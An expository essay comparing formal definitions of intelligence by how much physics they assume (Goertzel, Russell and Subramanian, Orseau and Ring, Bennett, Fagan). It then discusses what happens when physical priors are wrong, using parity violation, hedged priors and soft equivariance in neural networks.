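A definition of intelligence can depend on our world without mentioning gravity or electrons. For example, it can weight problems by how often they come up here, or require that a mind run on a real machine, with its energy use counted against it. Several researchers have written such definitions, which differ a lot in how much physics they use.

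### The everyday world

In 2008 Ben Goertzel argued that Legg and Hutter's approach could not explain practical intelligence without large additions. But he thought they had done the mathematics better than he had in his own early theory, which also started from Solomonoff's ideas.

His argument was about what he called the everyday world, the part of the physical world that people can perceive and act on directly, which excludes quantum tunnelling and the centres of stars. He thought this world has a lot of special structure, and that human minds succeed in it because they look for that structure first.

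One of Goertzel's examples was hierarchy. A house contains rooms, a kitchen contains drawers, and a drawer contains forks, so someone who wants a fork can ignore most of the house once they decide to look in the kitchen. Goertzel expected that looking for hierarchies would work much less well across all possible environments, even if those with short programs were given the most weight. Another example was symmetry, which is so common in nature that a mind inclined to look for it has an advantage. He also suggested that things close together in a hierarchy tend to be alike in other ways. Wolves and foxes are close on the family tree of animals and also look and behave alike, so knowing about one helps with the other.

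Goertzel thought there were a huge number of such properties. Apart from them, he said, intelligence is just finding patterns that show which actions tend to achieve which goals in which situations. He estimated that this general rule is well under 1% of what it takes to make a mind.

A universalist can reply that a general learner would discover hierarchy and symmetry from data. Goertzel agreed, but thought this might take an infeasible amount of computation. The ring of 100 cells in the previous section supports him, since knowing the form of its rule in advance saved little data but a lot of searching. The figure of 1% is harder to defend, because it was a guess and neural networks have since learned much of the everyday world's structure from data. A designer may therefore not have to supply the other 99%.

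Goertzel also saw a way to define the everyday world's problems formally, by starting with the universal prior and updating it on an enormous amount of real-world data. The prior suited to our world would then be what a universal agent would believe after living here long enough. Goertzel doubted that collections of text or photographs would be rich enough, and he wanted AI systems to learn in the real world or an accurate simulation of it, such as a virtual preschool. Language models have learned far more about daily life from text than his doubt would suggest.

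### Goertzel's formulas

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two measures for minds that are partly universal and partly specialised. They separate goals from environments, which Legg and Hutter had combined by letting the environment hand out the reward. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restated the first measure, pragmatic general intelligence, as

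Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(|T|) × V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over every environment μ, goal g and stretch of time T.

- ν(μ) (nu) is the probability of environment μ.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. It has nothing to do with Kosoy's γ, which shrank later rewards.
- τ(|T|) (tau) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a stretch of that length, and 0 if not. A year is a sensible length for growing wheat and an hour isn't. It can differ between goals and environments.
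- V(π, μ, g, T) is the reward that agent π can expect for pursuing the goal during that stretch.

Legg–Hutter intelligence is a special case, which takes three choices of weights to recover:

1. Make ν(μ) proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), so that simpler environments count more.
2. Let each environment include a reward figure in what the agent observes, and give the goal "collect that reward" a weight of 1 and every other goal 0.
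3. Set τ to 1 for stretches of a single step and 0 for longer ones. The sum then counts the expected reward at each step exactly once, which adds up to Legg and Hutter's V(π, μ).

The third choice doesn't make the agent short-sighted, because a sacrifice now is still worthwhile if it brings more reward at later steps. Legg and Hutter's weights add up to less than 1, so turning them into probabilities multiplies every score by the same constant and doesn't change the ranking.

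Other choices of ν reflect our world. In 2008 Goertzel suggested multiplying each problem's simplicity by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it belongs to a chosen set, such as the problems of everyday life. This factor can reverse the ranking of two agents, as changing the prior did for agents A and B.

However, the formula does not specify the physics, and Goertzel acknowledged that nobody knows the real distribution. One of his attempts to supply it was the "embodied communication prior", proposed in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009), which measures how simple something is by how easily agents with bodies can communicate it to each other. "Bring me that cup" would be very simple because the speaker can point, even though a program that recognises cups in camera images is long. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*,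 Goertzel and Monroe made the broader claim that any mind with limited resources will mix general principles, such as Solomonoff's, with structures that reflect the tasks and surroundings it grew up with.

The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, accounts for resources. It multiplies each term of the sum by η(Q)/Q and also sums over Q. Q is a single number that combines the computing time, memory and energy the agent uses, and η(Q) (eta) is the probability that it uses that much.

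Dividing by Q can favor agents that achieve almost nothing. Suppose one robot earns an expected reward of 0.9 using 100 units of resources, a second earns 0.6 using 20, and a third earns 0.05 using 1. Their scores are 0.009, 0.03 and 0.05, so the third robot ranks highest. Treating success and each kind of resource as separate objectives, an alternative Goertzel mentions, avoids this problem. But then many pairs of agents can't be ranked, because one does better and the other uses less.

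Goertzel also defined intellectual breadth, which is the entropy of an agent's success across contexts. An agent equally efficient in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that succeeds in only one of them has a breadth of zero. An agent that performs equally badly in all eight, with success just above zero, also has a breadth of 3 bits. Breadth therefore does not measure skill, which is why Goertzel keeps the two separate.

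### The best program for a given machine

An agent can score well on efficiency and still take a week to make a decision it needed in a second. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this problem by choosing the computer first, in a definition called bounded optimality. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Orseau and Ring, states the definition formally.

At each step the computer runs the agent's program for a fixed time, say a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer takes a default action and the program keeps calculating. A program's value is its average utility over a set of environments, each weighted by its probability. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that fits on the same machine has a higher value.

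Suppose one chess program needs ten minutes to find an excellent move, and another finds a decent move in a hundredth of a second. If each move is limited to a hundredth of a second, the quick program is better, because the slow one keeps making default moves. On a machine 60,000 times as fast, the slow program finishes in time and is better. AIXI would make default moves forever, because it never finishes its first calculation on any machine.

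The physical facts here are the speed and memory of one particular computer. A finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so one of them must be the best, but even 1,000 bits of memory allow 2^1,000 candidates.

The definition of bounded optimality doesn't specify a set of environments, so it can be combined with the universal prior. Orseau and Ring combined the two, replacing the specific machine with a limit on computing steps and memory, and allowed programs to rewrite themselves. No computer can work out which program is best by their definition, but that program would run on an ordinary computer.

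### Agents that their world runs

In every definition so far, the agent is outside its world, and nothing in the world can damage its memory or switch it off. Orseau and Ring warned that an agent may take very large risks if it doesn't realise that something could alter its computer.

They put the agent into the world in two steps. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, but an outside computer still runs the code. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs next. This step alone rules out an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every world, because an environment that can read the agent's code can always give zero reward to one particular program and full reward to all the others.

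In the second step, the outside computer disappears and the environment runs the agent too. An embedded agent of this kind gets only as much computing as its world provides. Its value is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [wₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

- π₁ is the program that engineers start with. The definition picks the π₁ with the highest value among all programs of up to a chosen length.
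- πₜ is whatever the world has put in the agent's place by step t. The sum runs over all the possibilities.
- ρ (rho) gives the probability of each possibility, given what came before.
- u is the utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1, and wₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1.

The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, because both are changes to a memory that the agent and the world share. The length limit applies only to π₁, and afterwards the agent can grow as large as the world allows.

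Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. If the limit is 10,000 bits, the engineers choose the starting states of the cells in a 100 by 100 square. The cells around it can start in any state. Part of the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. If a glider has a 1% chance of destroying the heart at each step, the heart lasts 100 steps on average. With a design that stops nine out of ten of these gliders, the heart lasts 1,000 steps on average, so that design has a higher value.

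If a thick wall stopped every glider, the best agent would be a wall. Orseau and Ring expect that survival may require a pattern that learns about its surroundings and reacts to them. Whether it does depends on how varied and dangerous the surroundings are, which in turn depends on ρ.

For ρ they recommend a universal prior, biased with all the knowledge about our world that people think is relevant. They would also accept an accurate model of the real world alone, but they consider this unrealistic because nobody is certain what the true environment is. They admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ, meaning the universe we live in. So the definition takes from physics only that minds are made of the same stuff as everything else and can be destroyed. It assumes no particular physical laws and would work unchanged in the Game of Life. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also places the agent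 inside the world and leaves the laws open.

The definition scores a design rather than a creature at some later moment, because the only real choice is the one the engineers make at the start. Once the world is running, the boundary between agent and environment may blur, and the heart may drift away from the cells it started in.

### Bennett's objection to software minds

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that software on its own can't be intelligent, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The same string of bits might raise one robot's arm and lower another's. He calls the usual picture of AI "computational dualism" because it resembles Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. Software corresponds to the mind, and the interpreter to the gland.

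Bennett writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter, and f₃ the body and its surroundings. He says any claim about f₁ alone is subjective because its truth depends on f₂. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI can score almost as low as any agent if the scorer uses a different universal machine from the one AIXI uses.

That result fits the charge only loosely, because the universal machine in Leike and Hutter's proof is the language that determines which worlds count as simple, both in AIXI's prior and in the score, not the hardware that AIXI runs on. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is a policy, which already includes whatever the hardware does with the software's output. A robot with a new processor may have a new policy, which then gets its own score. Legg and Hutter could therefore agree with Bennett that software alone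 has no intelligence, but they can't stop the score from depending on the scorer's choice of universal machine.

Bennett's alternative starts with the possible states of the world and assumes nothing about what those states contain. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. Any body or computer can represent only a finite set of facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A task consists of partial descriptions and the correct ways to complete them, and a policy is a statement that limits which completions the system can choose. Thinking is then just a change in the state of the world, so there is no separate mind for an interpreter to connect to the world.

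When several policies fit the examples, Bennett chooses the weakest, meaning the one compatible with the most descriptions. Solomonoff would favour the shortest. Suppose a system's vocabulary has four facts, which can occur in any combination:

- the lamp is on
- it is dark
- it is foggy
- the radio is on

A description lists some of the facts and leaves the rest open, so there are 16 descriptions. The system has learned that when it is dark, the correct completions are the four that include the lamp being on. Two policies give exactly those four. "The lamp is on" is compatible with eight descriptions, and "the lamp is on and it is dark" with four, so under Bennett's rule the system chooses the first, weaker policy. Suppose the system then encounters fog in daylight. The first policy lets it turn the lamp on, while the second allows only descriptions in which it is also dark. If the lamp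 should be on in fog, only the weaker policy is right.

The weaker policy is also the shorter one here, but choosing the weakest policy and choosing the shortest can give different results, because length depends on the notation. Bennett reports experiments in which weak policies generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as simple ones. He also cites a proof that no other rule for choosing policies needs fewer examples, if all tasks are equally likely.

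He assumes equally likely tasks because any other distribution would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. Wolpert's argument applies to this prior as much as to any other. Finding food and avoiding predators come up far more often in an animal's life than a task drawn at random from all possible tasks, so anyone who treats the random task as the better standard has to explain why. Goertzel takes nearly the opposite position and thinks most of intelligence comes from the particular distribution of everyday problems.

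The number of descriptions also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose an engineer adds two facts that can occur freely alongside one policy but never alongside another. The first policy's count quadruples and the second's stays the same, which can reverse their order. Bennett answers that a vocabulary represents a real body and isn't just notation. To find an upper limit on intelligence, he therefore also chooses the vocabulary that leaves the most room for generalisation. He measures that room as the number of descriptions compatible with the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. For the lamp it is 8 − 4, or 4. Reaching the limit would require a search through infinitely many vocabularies.

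Although this theory refers often to bodies, it uses very little physics. It requires minds to be part of the world and to have finitely many configurations. Both conditions could hold in a universe with entirely different laws.

### Work per unit of lost information

Goertzel's Q included energy as one resource among several. Fagan puts energy and the loss of information at the centre, and defines intelligence as

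χ = W ÷ I_irr

W is the work that an agent does on its surroundings. I_irr is the information it processes irreversibly, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Resetting a memory cell to 0, for example, is irreversible because nobody can tell afterwards whether it held a 0 or a 1.

Suppose a controller erases 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, while it gets 10 joules of useful work done. Its intelligence is 0.014 joules per nat. A controller that gets the same work done while erasing 500 bits is twice as intelligent. If two computers always play the same chess moves, the one that erases less information is more intelligent by this measure, although their Legg–Hutter scores must be the same.

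The theory makes four main assumptions about the physics:

- The agent and its environment affect each other only through definite channels, such as sensors and motors.
- Each piece of stored information corresponds to a stable physical state, like a ball lying in one of several valleys. The hills between the valleys depend on a conserved quantity, usually energy.
- Anything that reshapes the valleys does so slowly enough for the ball to settle.
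- The agent's behaviour over time splits into a reversible part, which preserves information, and a dissipative part, which destroys it and produces entropy.

From these, Fagan derives a lower bound on how much of a conserved quantity is dissipated when information is erased. Merging m equally likely states into one dissipates at least α × λ × ln m. For heat, α is Boltzmann's constant and λ is the temperature, which gives Landauer's principle, a well-known result in the physics of computing. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Fagan's version also covers other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum.

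In an earlier version of the paper, W included only work towards a goal. In the current version, from March 2026, W includes all the work-like change the agent causes, and goal-directed work is used only in a secondary measure. Undirected disruption can therefore raise the main score.

#### The limits that follow

Some of the limits Fagan derives apply to ordinary agents. How fast an agent can take in information depends on how much its input varies and how sharply its sensors respond. For example, a thermometer provides no new information if it is broken or if the room's temperature never changes. The information an agent can take in limits the work it can do, however efficiently it computes. Fagan also argues that an agent that can preserve only a finite amount of information can't form a fully faithful model of its own internal dynamics.

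Other limits bring in gravity. Fagan considers an observer who wants to record everything about a black hole, and states the result as a conjecture with a supporting derivation. Measure distances in multiples of the black hole's radius and masses in multiples of its mass. At distance x, the observer's memory must have a mass of at least 1/x. The black hole and the memory together would form a larger black hole with a radius of 1 + 1/x, and the observer has to stay outside it:

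x > 1 + 1/x

This holds only if the distance x is greater than about 1.618, the golden ratio. At a distance of 1.5, the memory alone would be heavy enough to engulf the observer. An observer who also has to carry the fuel for the measurement must stay beyond about 2.52. These limits don't affect any real mind, but they show how much a physical definition can depend on a specific theory, since the numbers would change in a universe with a different law of gravity.

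#### What the ratio measures

Like Goertzel's efficiency measure, Fagan's ratio can give a higher score for something other than intelligence. If an engineer gives the first controller a motor that does 10,000 joules of useful work instead of 10, the goal-directed score rises a thousandfold, although the controller makes the same decisions.

One reply is that the motor's waste heat should count too. If the motor is part of the agent and wastes one joule at room temperature, it produces entropy equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁰ nats, far more than the controller's 693. But then the score mostly measures the quality of the motor. Fagan says the measures are relative to the chosen boundary around the system and level of detail. Those choices can change a score enormously, much as the choice of universal machine can change a Legg–Hutter score.

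Many goals don't involve much energy. A mathematician, for example, may do almost no physical work to finish a proof. The earlier version of the paper allows W to be a reduction in error or uncertainty when no energy measure is suitable. This makes the theory more widely usable, but an agent scored in joules per nat can't be compared with one scored in errors per nat.

Some related proposals don't centre on such a ratio. Chen, Cambria and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence is Physical*, argue that intelligence can't be understood as a purely formal process, and that it emerges from interactions of energy, matter and information at nested levels, from basic physical structures up to life, nervous systems and adaptive behaviour. A forum post, *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, looks for a property shared by bacteria, plants, brains and civilisations. It proposes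 the degree to which a system uses information and feedback to gather energy and other resources and direct them into work that serves its goals, while maintaining itself. The word "adaptive" helps with the motor example, because a bigger motor doesn't make a controller better at adapting.

### The physical facts that each definition uses

| Definition | Physical facts it uses | Does it apply in the Game of Life? |
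| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic general intelligence (Goertzel) | How often each problem occurs in our world | Yes, with different weights |
| Efficient version (Goertzel) | The same, plus the resources used | Yes, with different weights |
| Bounded optimality (Russell and Subramanian) | The speed and memory of one machine | Yes, for a machine built there |
| Space-time embedded intelligence (Orseau and Ring) | The world runs the agent and can alter it | Yes |
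| Weakest policy (Bennett) | Minds are part of the world and finite | Yes |
| Work per nat (Fagan) | Conservation laws and entropy production | Apparently not, since it has no counterpart of energy |

None of these formulas refers to a specific particle, such as the electron. Özkural's proposal is more closely tied to a particular physics, because it measures a program by the size of the device that runs it, and the smallest possible device depends on what matter is made of.

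The table also shows two separate ways to bring in physics. Goertzel's measures specify which problems matter, but include almost nothing about what an agent is made of. Orseau and Ring, Bennett and Fagan describe the agent in much more detail and leave open which problems it will meet. Only the first approach answers Kosoy's question about why intelligence works in our world, and only if someone sets the weights. An agent can't work out which of two unmarked buttons to press just from knowing that it is finite and mortal, or that forgetting takes energy.

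### Solutions found in one place and used in another

People often solve a problem in one place and use the solution somewhere else. An engineer in California can design a parachute for a Mars lander. It seems natural to say that her intelligence lies in designing the parachute, and that it would be the same if the rocket blew up on launch. If so, a definition of intelligence should describe the ability to find solutions and leave out the environment. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every kind of agent for a similar reason.

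This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by results in a single place, and it is a real problem for Fagan. A rocket design that nobody uses does no further work on the world, so the engineer's score depends on whether anyone uses it.

This objection has less force against a definition that averages over many situations in our universe. California and Mars are different environments, but the same laws of motion hold in both, so a calculation made in one can be useful in the other. If the laws changed on the way to Mars, the engineer would need to know how, and skill at finding solutions would not replace that knowledge. A distribution like Goertzel's can include both Earth and Mars, so a design that would usually work can earn credit even if one rocket explodes.

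Finding the solution also depends on the surroundings. The engineer uses a computer, and her notes don't change overnight. Bennett makes the related point that when someone solves a problem with pen and paper, part of the thinking takes place on the paper.

A definition tied to our world can still count success at problems about worlds that don't exist, which an objector might think it leaves out. A physicist can work out how planets would move if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, and a player can master a video game in which nothing falls. Success at such problems looks like a sign of intelligence. The definition can count it because the physicist's equations and the player's console are physical objects in our world, and a correct answer or a high score can be a goal like any other. In Goertzel's formula, γ would give these goals some weight. That weight would depend on which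 imaginary worlds people here care about, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend only on the length of each world's program.

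## What happens when the physical assumptions are wrong or too narrow

A theory of intelligence that builds in physics faces two objections. The physics may be false, and an agent that relies on it may make mistakes it can't correct. Or the physics may be true, and the theory may still leave out minds and problems it ought to cover. Experiments can show that a law is false, but not which minds a theory of intelligence ought to cover, because that depends partly on what people want "intelligence" to mean.

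### How mirror symmetry failed

One of the forces of nature lacks mirror symmetry, though physicists were once confident that it had it. Mirror symmetry, or parity, means that the mirror image of any possible physical process is also possible. Eugene Wigner brought it into quantum mechanics in 1927, and it quickly became an established principle (Franklin, 2005, *The Violation of Parity Conservation*). Wolfgang Pauli even rejected a theory by Hermann Weyl because its equations changed when left and right were swapped.

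By the mid-1950s, physicists were puzzled by two particles that seemed to have the same mass and lifetime but decayed differently, one into two pions (lighter particles) and the other into three. If mirror symmetry held, they couldn't be the same particle. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, reviewed the existing experiments and found good evidence for the symmetry in electromagnetism and in the strong force, which holds nuclei together. Physicists had assumed that the symmetry also held for the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay, but Lee and Yang found no evidence that it did.

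Most physicists expected the symmetry to survive. Richard Feynman bet 50 to 1 that it would, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1956* (2022). Franklin adds that Feynman thought the real odds were about a million to one, but wouldn't bet that much on anything.

Chien-Shiung Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) tested mirror symmetry in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, using radioactive cobalt-60, whose nuclei spin and emit electrons as they decay. They cooled a thin layer of cobalt to near absolute zero, lined up the spins with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons that came out of the top. Then they reversed the field to flip the spins. A mirror beside the apparatus would also show the spins reversed, without swapping top and bottom, so under mirror symmetry the count should have stayed the same. It changed considerably, because more electrons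 flew out against the direction of the spin than along it. The difference faded within minutes as the sample warmed up and the spins fell out of line.

Bietenholz (2024) illustrates the question with a phone call to an extraterrestrial, in which the caller must explain what "left" and "right" mean. Using Wu's result, the caller can ask the extraterrestrial to line up some cobalt nuclei and look at them from the side where most of the electrons come out. The direction the nuclei turn is what we call clockwise, provided the extraterrestrial's cobalt isn't antimatter.

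The evidence could have come much earlier. Around 1930, Richard Cox and his student Carl Chase bounced electrons from a radioactive source off two targets in a row and found that the counts differed between paths that were mirror images of each other. Franklin reports that nobody, including the experimenters, saw what this meant for parity. The experimenters had never considered that the laws of physics might be asymmetric, and one of Cox's collaborators later said that they hardly understood parity at the time.

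Physicists kept their other principles when they gave up mirror symmetry. Lee and Yang had already checked several of them and found that the weak force seemed to conserve energy, momentum and electric charge. They also noted that mirror symmetry could still hold in a broader sense if every kind of particle had a mirror-image partner and our surroundings happened to contain mostly one member of each pair. The laws would then be symmetric, but an agent that assumed its own data were symmetric would still be wrong.

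### A prior probability of zero

Someone who shared Feynman's private odds could still have learned from Wu's electron counts. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the electrons go against the spin, where mirror symmetry predicts 50%. Each electron shifts the odds against mirror symmetry by about 0.029 bits on average. Odds of a million to one are about 20 bits, so about 700 electrons would make them even. Odds of 50 to 1 would become even after about 200.

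An agent that gave asymmetric laws a probability of zero could never learn that one is true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of a law by a number that depends on the data, and zero times any number is zero. After 700 billion electrons, the agent would still be certain of mirror symmetry. It would believe whichever symmetric explanation fitted best, such as a stray magnetic field or a faulty counter. Wu and colleagues tested for magnetic effects with samples in which the cobalt nuclei weren't lined up, and the asymmetry disappeared. The agent would need a more contrived explanation after each such test.

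Pauli seemed to give Weyl's theory a prior of zero, but he accepted Wu's result soon after he heard of it. People seem able to revise even the principles they use to reject theories. An agent with a fixed prior can do this only if the prior already gives the alternatives nonzero probability.

Even a true assumption can hinder an agent if it allows no exceptions. In 1700, a prior that required causes to act locally would have excluded Newton's law of gravity, which isn't local. Einstein's theory of gravity later restored locality, so the assumption was right. But for two centuries, an agent with that prior would have had to look for a local substitute for the best theory of planetary motion.

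In an online discussion, one defender of AIXI granted that inborn priors are much better for typical human surroundings. But they said that relativity and nearly all of quantum mechanics stopped seeming paradoxical once they assumed only that the universe was computational, and not that it was spatial or temporal in the familiar way. This is one person's experience, but there is some historical support for it. A physical prior written in 1850 would probably have included a single time shared by the whole universe, which is incompatible with relativity.

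The universal prior also assigns zero probability to some worlds, because it leaves out those that no program can simulate. Suppose shops sold a box that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every case, so the universal prior contains no world where the box is always right. Kosoy replied to such an example that an agent could still learn how the box's answers relate to its other observations, and could use the box like any other equipment. It could never establish by computable tests that the box was infallible, but neither could a human. Others thought that a box that had passed every test anyone could devise should be believed. Either way, leaving out these worlds is much less harmful than ruling out violations of mirror symmetry, a mistake that observing a few hundred electrons would reveal.

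### A hedged prior

An agent can assume physics without ruling anything else out. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.999 to a physical prior P and 0.001 to a universal prior U:

M(x) = 0.999 × P(x) + 0.001 × U(x)

Let M(x), P(x) and U(x) be the probabilities that the agent, the physical prior and the universal prior give to a sequence of observations x. Since M(x) is at least 0.999 × P(x), recording the observations from the agent's whole life with its own predictions takes at most log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014, bits more than recording them with the physical prior's. M(x) is also at least 0.001 × U(x), so even if the physics is completely wrong, the agent needs at most log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits more than it would with the universal prior alone.

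| Weight on the universal prior | Most it can cost if the physics is right | Most it can cost if the physics is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One in a thousand | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits |
| One in a million | 0.0000014 bits | 20 bits |
| Zero | Nothing | No limit |

This is a very good trade, because by Solomonoff's bound 10 extra bits allow only about 14 more fifty-fifty guesses about things that the true laws determine. In the cobalt example, suppose the universal prior gives the asymmetric law a probability of one in a million. The hedged agent starts it at one in a billion, so it needs about 1,000 electrons to reach even odds, instead of the 700 needed by an agent that uses only the universal prior.

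The hedge is less attractive if the physical prior is a single block, because the whole prior then fails when mirror symmetry does. The agent has to rely on whatever the universal prior has learned about everything else, including gravity and electricity. With Hutter's lower guess for the length of our physical laws, that learning could take 16,000 bits.

An agent would do better to hedge each assumption separately. If it has 20 independent assumptions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, it loses at most 0.03 bits when they all hold. If one fails, it loses about 10 bits and keeps the other 19 assumptions. Physicists did something similar in 1957, when they gave up mirror symmetry for the weak force and kept the conservation of energy.

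### Where the hedge gives no protection

No computer can run the universal part of this prior, so an engineer has to replace it with a family of hypotheses that a computer can handle. The true laws may lie outside both that family and the assumed physics. If they do, the 10-bit limit compares the agent with a predictor that may itself be poor.

An agent that is part of the world can't simulate a world that contains itself, so some gap between its model and the world is unavoidable. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Kosoy compared this to a paradox of self-reference, because an agent that hears a prediction of its action can do the opposite.

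The bound also covers only predictions. Kosoy's left-arm agent kept its arm down if it gave hell a probability above about 1.1%. Suppose the assumed physics implies that lifting an arm is harmless. The hedged prior then can't give the danger a probability above 0.1%, whatever probability the universal part gives it, so the agent lifts its arm. This removes an unfounded fear if the physics is right, but if the physics is wrong and the danger is real, the agent goes to hell. It loses everything it could have gained from then on, even though its prediction loss is still within the 10-bit bound. An agent using only a universal prior that gave hell a 2% probability would have kept its arm down.

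The exact weights have little effect on prediction but can determine what the agent does. If the universal part assigns the danger a 50% probability, a weight of 0.001 on that part makes the total probability 0.05%, and the agent lifts its arm. With a weight of 0.05, the total is 2.5%, and the agent keeps its arm down. The larger weight would increase the agent's prediction loss by at most 0.07 bits if the physics is right. As long as the agent keeps its arm down, it may get no evidence about which weight was better.

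### Symmetry as a preference

Engineers can bias a network towards a symmetry without requiring it. In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021), each layer is the sum of two parts, one that satisfies the symmetry exactly and one that is unconstrained. Training penalises large parameters in the unconstrained part much more heavily (100,000 times as heavily in some of the experiments), so the network uses that part only for what the symmetric part can't fit.

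Finzi and colleagues tried this on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the soft network did about as well as the strict network, which required the symmetry. When wind blew on the pendulum and made the symmetry approximate, the soft network beat both the strict network and an ordinary one. When they deliberately chose a symmetry that the system didn't have, the strict network couldn't predict accurately, while the soft network matched the ordinary one.

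In one image test, a soft preference for convolutional structure kept nearly all the benefit of requiring it. An ordinary network without built-in structure misclassified 37.6% of the images in a standard collection. A convolutional network misclassified 12.0%, and a network that favored the convolutional structure without requiring it misclassified 12.6%.

The method had mixed results for simulated robots. It helped most of them learn to move with less experience, but training became unstable for the humanoid. When predicting a swimming robot's movements 100 steps ahead, the soft network had an error of 2.75%, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary network. For a four-legged robot, the soft network's error was higher, at 20% compared with 16%. Engineers also had to specify what each number in the robot's description represented, such as an angle or a velocity, because that determines how a reflection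 changes the number.

A strict symmetry is most valuable when an agent meets situations unlike those it trained on. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained small models to predict movement from a limited range of orientations. The strictly symmetric model's error was the same in every new orientation, as a theorem guarantees, while an ordinary model's error typically grew 13-fold in two dimensions and 17-fold in three. But the theorem does not guarantee that the error is low, and in the three-dimensional test the symmetric model's error was still 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would move.

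Training the ordinary model on rotated copies closed most of this gap, and its error then differed between orientations by a factor of only 1.06 to 1.46. Wang also deliberately broke the symmetry of the simulated world. The strict model's error in new orientations rose but stayed below the ordinary model's even past the halfway point. These experiments ran on a laptop, so the factors may be very different for large models. A strict assumption can evidently help when it is only partly true, but the strict network that Finzi and colleagues gave the wrong symmetry shows that this has a limit.

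Recent work is mostly about controlling how soft the preference for symmetry is. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) restrict a network's parameters to combinations that the symmetry changes by no more than a chosen amount. When that limit is zero, the network is exactly symmetric. Raising it gives the network more freedom, with a proven bound on how asymmetric it can become. The method works on already trained networks. On ImageNet, a large and competitive image test, it both improved performance and made the networks more symmetric.

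Papers disagree about some design choices. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) criticises the two-part layer because the free part can also learn symmetric functions, so the network represents the same thing twice. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) points out that some methods break the symmetry permanently, so the finished network lacks it. *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation* (2026) questions whether a network's symmetry must be adjusted to the data. It instead adds a separate path, with a limited connection to the symmetric network, to capture asymmetries. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, data augmentation is still the most common soft method.

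In most of these cases, the laws of physics have the symmetry but the agent's situation doesn't. Wind has a direction, photographers usually hold their cameras upright, and a robot may get a reward for walking forwards. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) adds two more examples, the edges of a region and information that the agent can't see. An agent with correct physics can therefore still go wrong by assuming that its data are as symmetric as the laws.

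### Is rationality more fundamental than physics?

Kosoy has given a reason to keep physics out of the theory's foundations even if the assumed physics is exactly right. She argued that rationality is even more fundamental than physics, in the sense that it covers how to form correct beliefs, including beliefs about physics.

Kosoy was replying to an essay that doubted whether intelligence has a simple theory. She argued that we should expect simple theories of fundamental things but not of arbitrary examples. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, but a simple theory can describe which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. Similarly, a human brain is full of accidents of evolution, while the theory of intelligence is about all possible minds. Kosoy also thought that one could regard Solomonoff's method as the ultimate physical law, since it is a rule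 for making predictions that generates all the other rules. She added that this would be impractical for now, because people know how to calculate with physics but not with models of rationality.

One commenter objected that only the physical world really exists, and that everything else is a model for navigating it. Kosoy replied that physics, as she used the word, is also a set of models, and that rationality supplies the rules for making them. The essayist wasn't convinced that this made intelligence simple, because mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complicated than the game.

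Another difficulty is that what people need to discover a law can depend on that law. People used thermometers to find out how heat behaves, and thermometers work only because heat behaves that way. Similarly, people needed scientific reasoning to discover physics, but such reasoning may succeed only in worlds that are regular enough. Kosoy's own research programme allows for this, since its goal is to find a prior restricted enough to learn from.

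Her argument is therefore stronger against specific laws than against general regularities. A definition of intelligence that assumes the correct law for the weak force can't explain what was clever about Lee, Yang and Wu, because it leaves them nothing to discover, and one that assumes mirror symmetry makes their discovery impossible. But Wu's team had to assume that cobalt behaves the same way from one day to the next. Without some regularity of that kind, they couldn't have learned anything from one experiment about the next.

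### Simulated worlds, other universes and mathematics

A program can spend its whole existence in a simulated world with laws unlike ours. In Pac-Man, the character leaves through a tunnel on one side of the screen and comes back on the other. A programmer can make a world where objects appear from nothing, or where every falling object drifts to the left. A mind that quickly learned the rules of such a world would seem intelligent, and a prior that allowed only our laws would handicap it.

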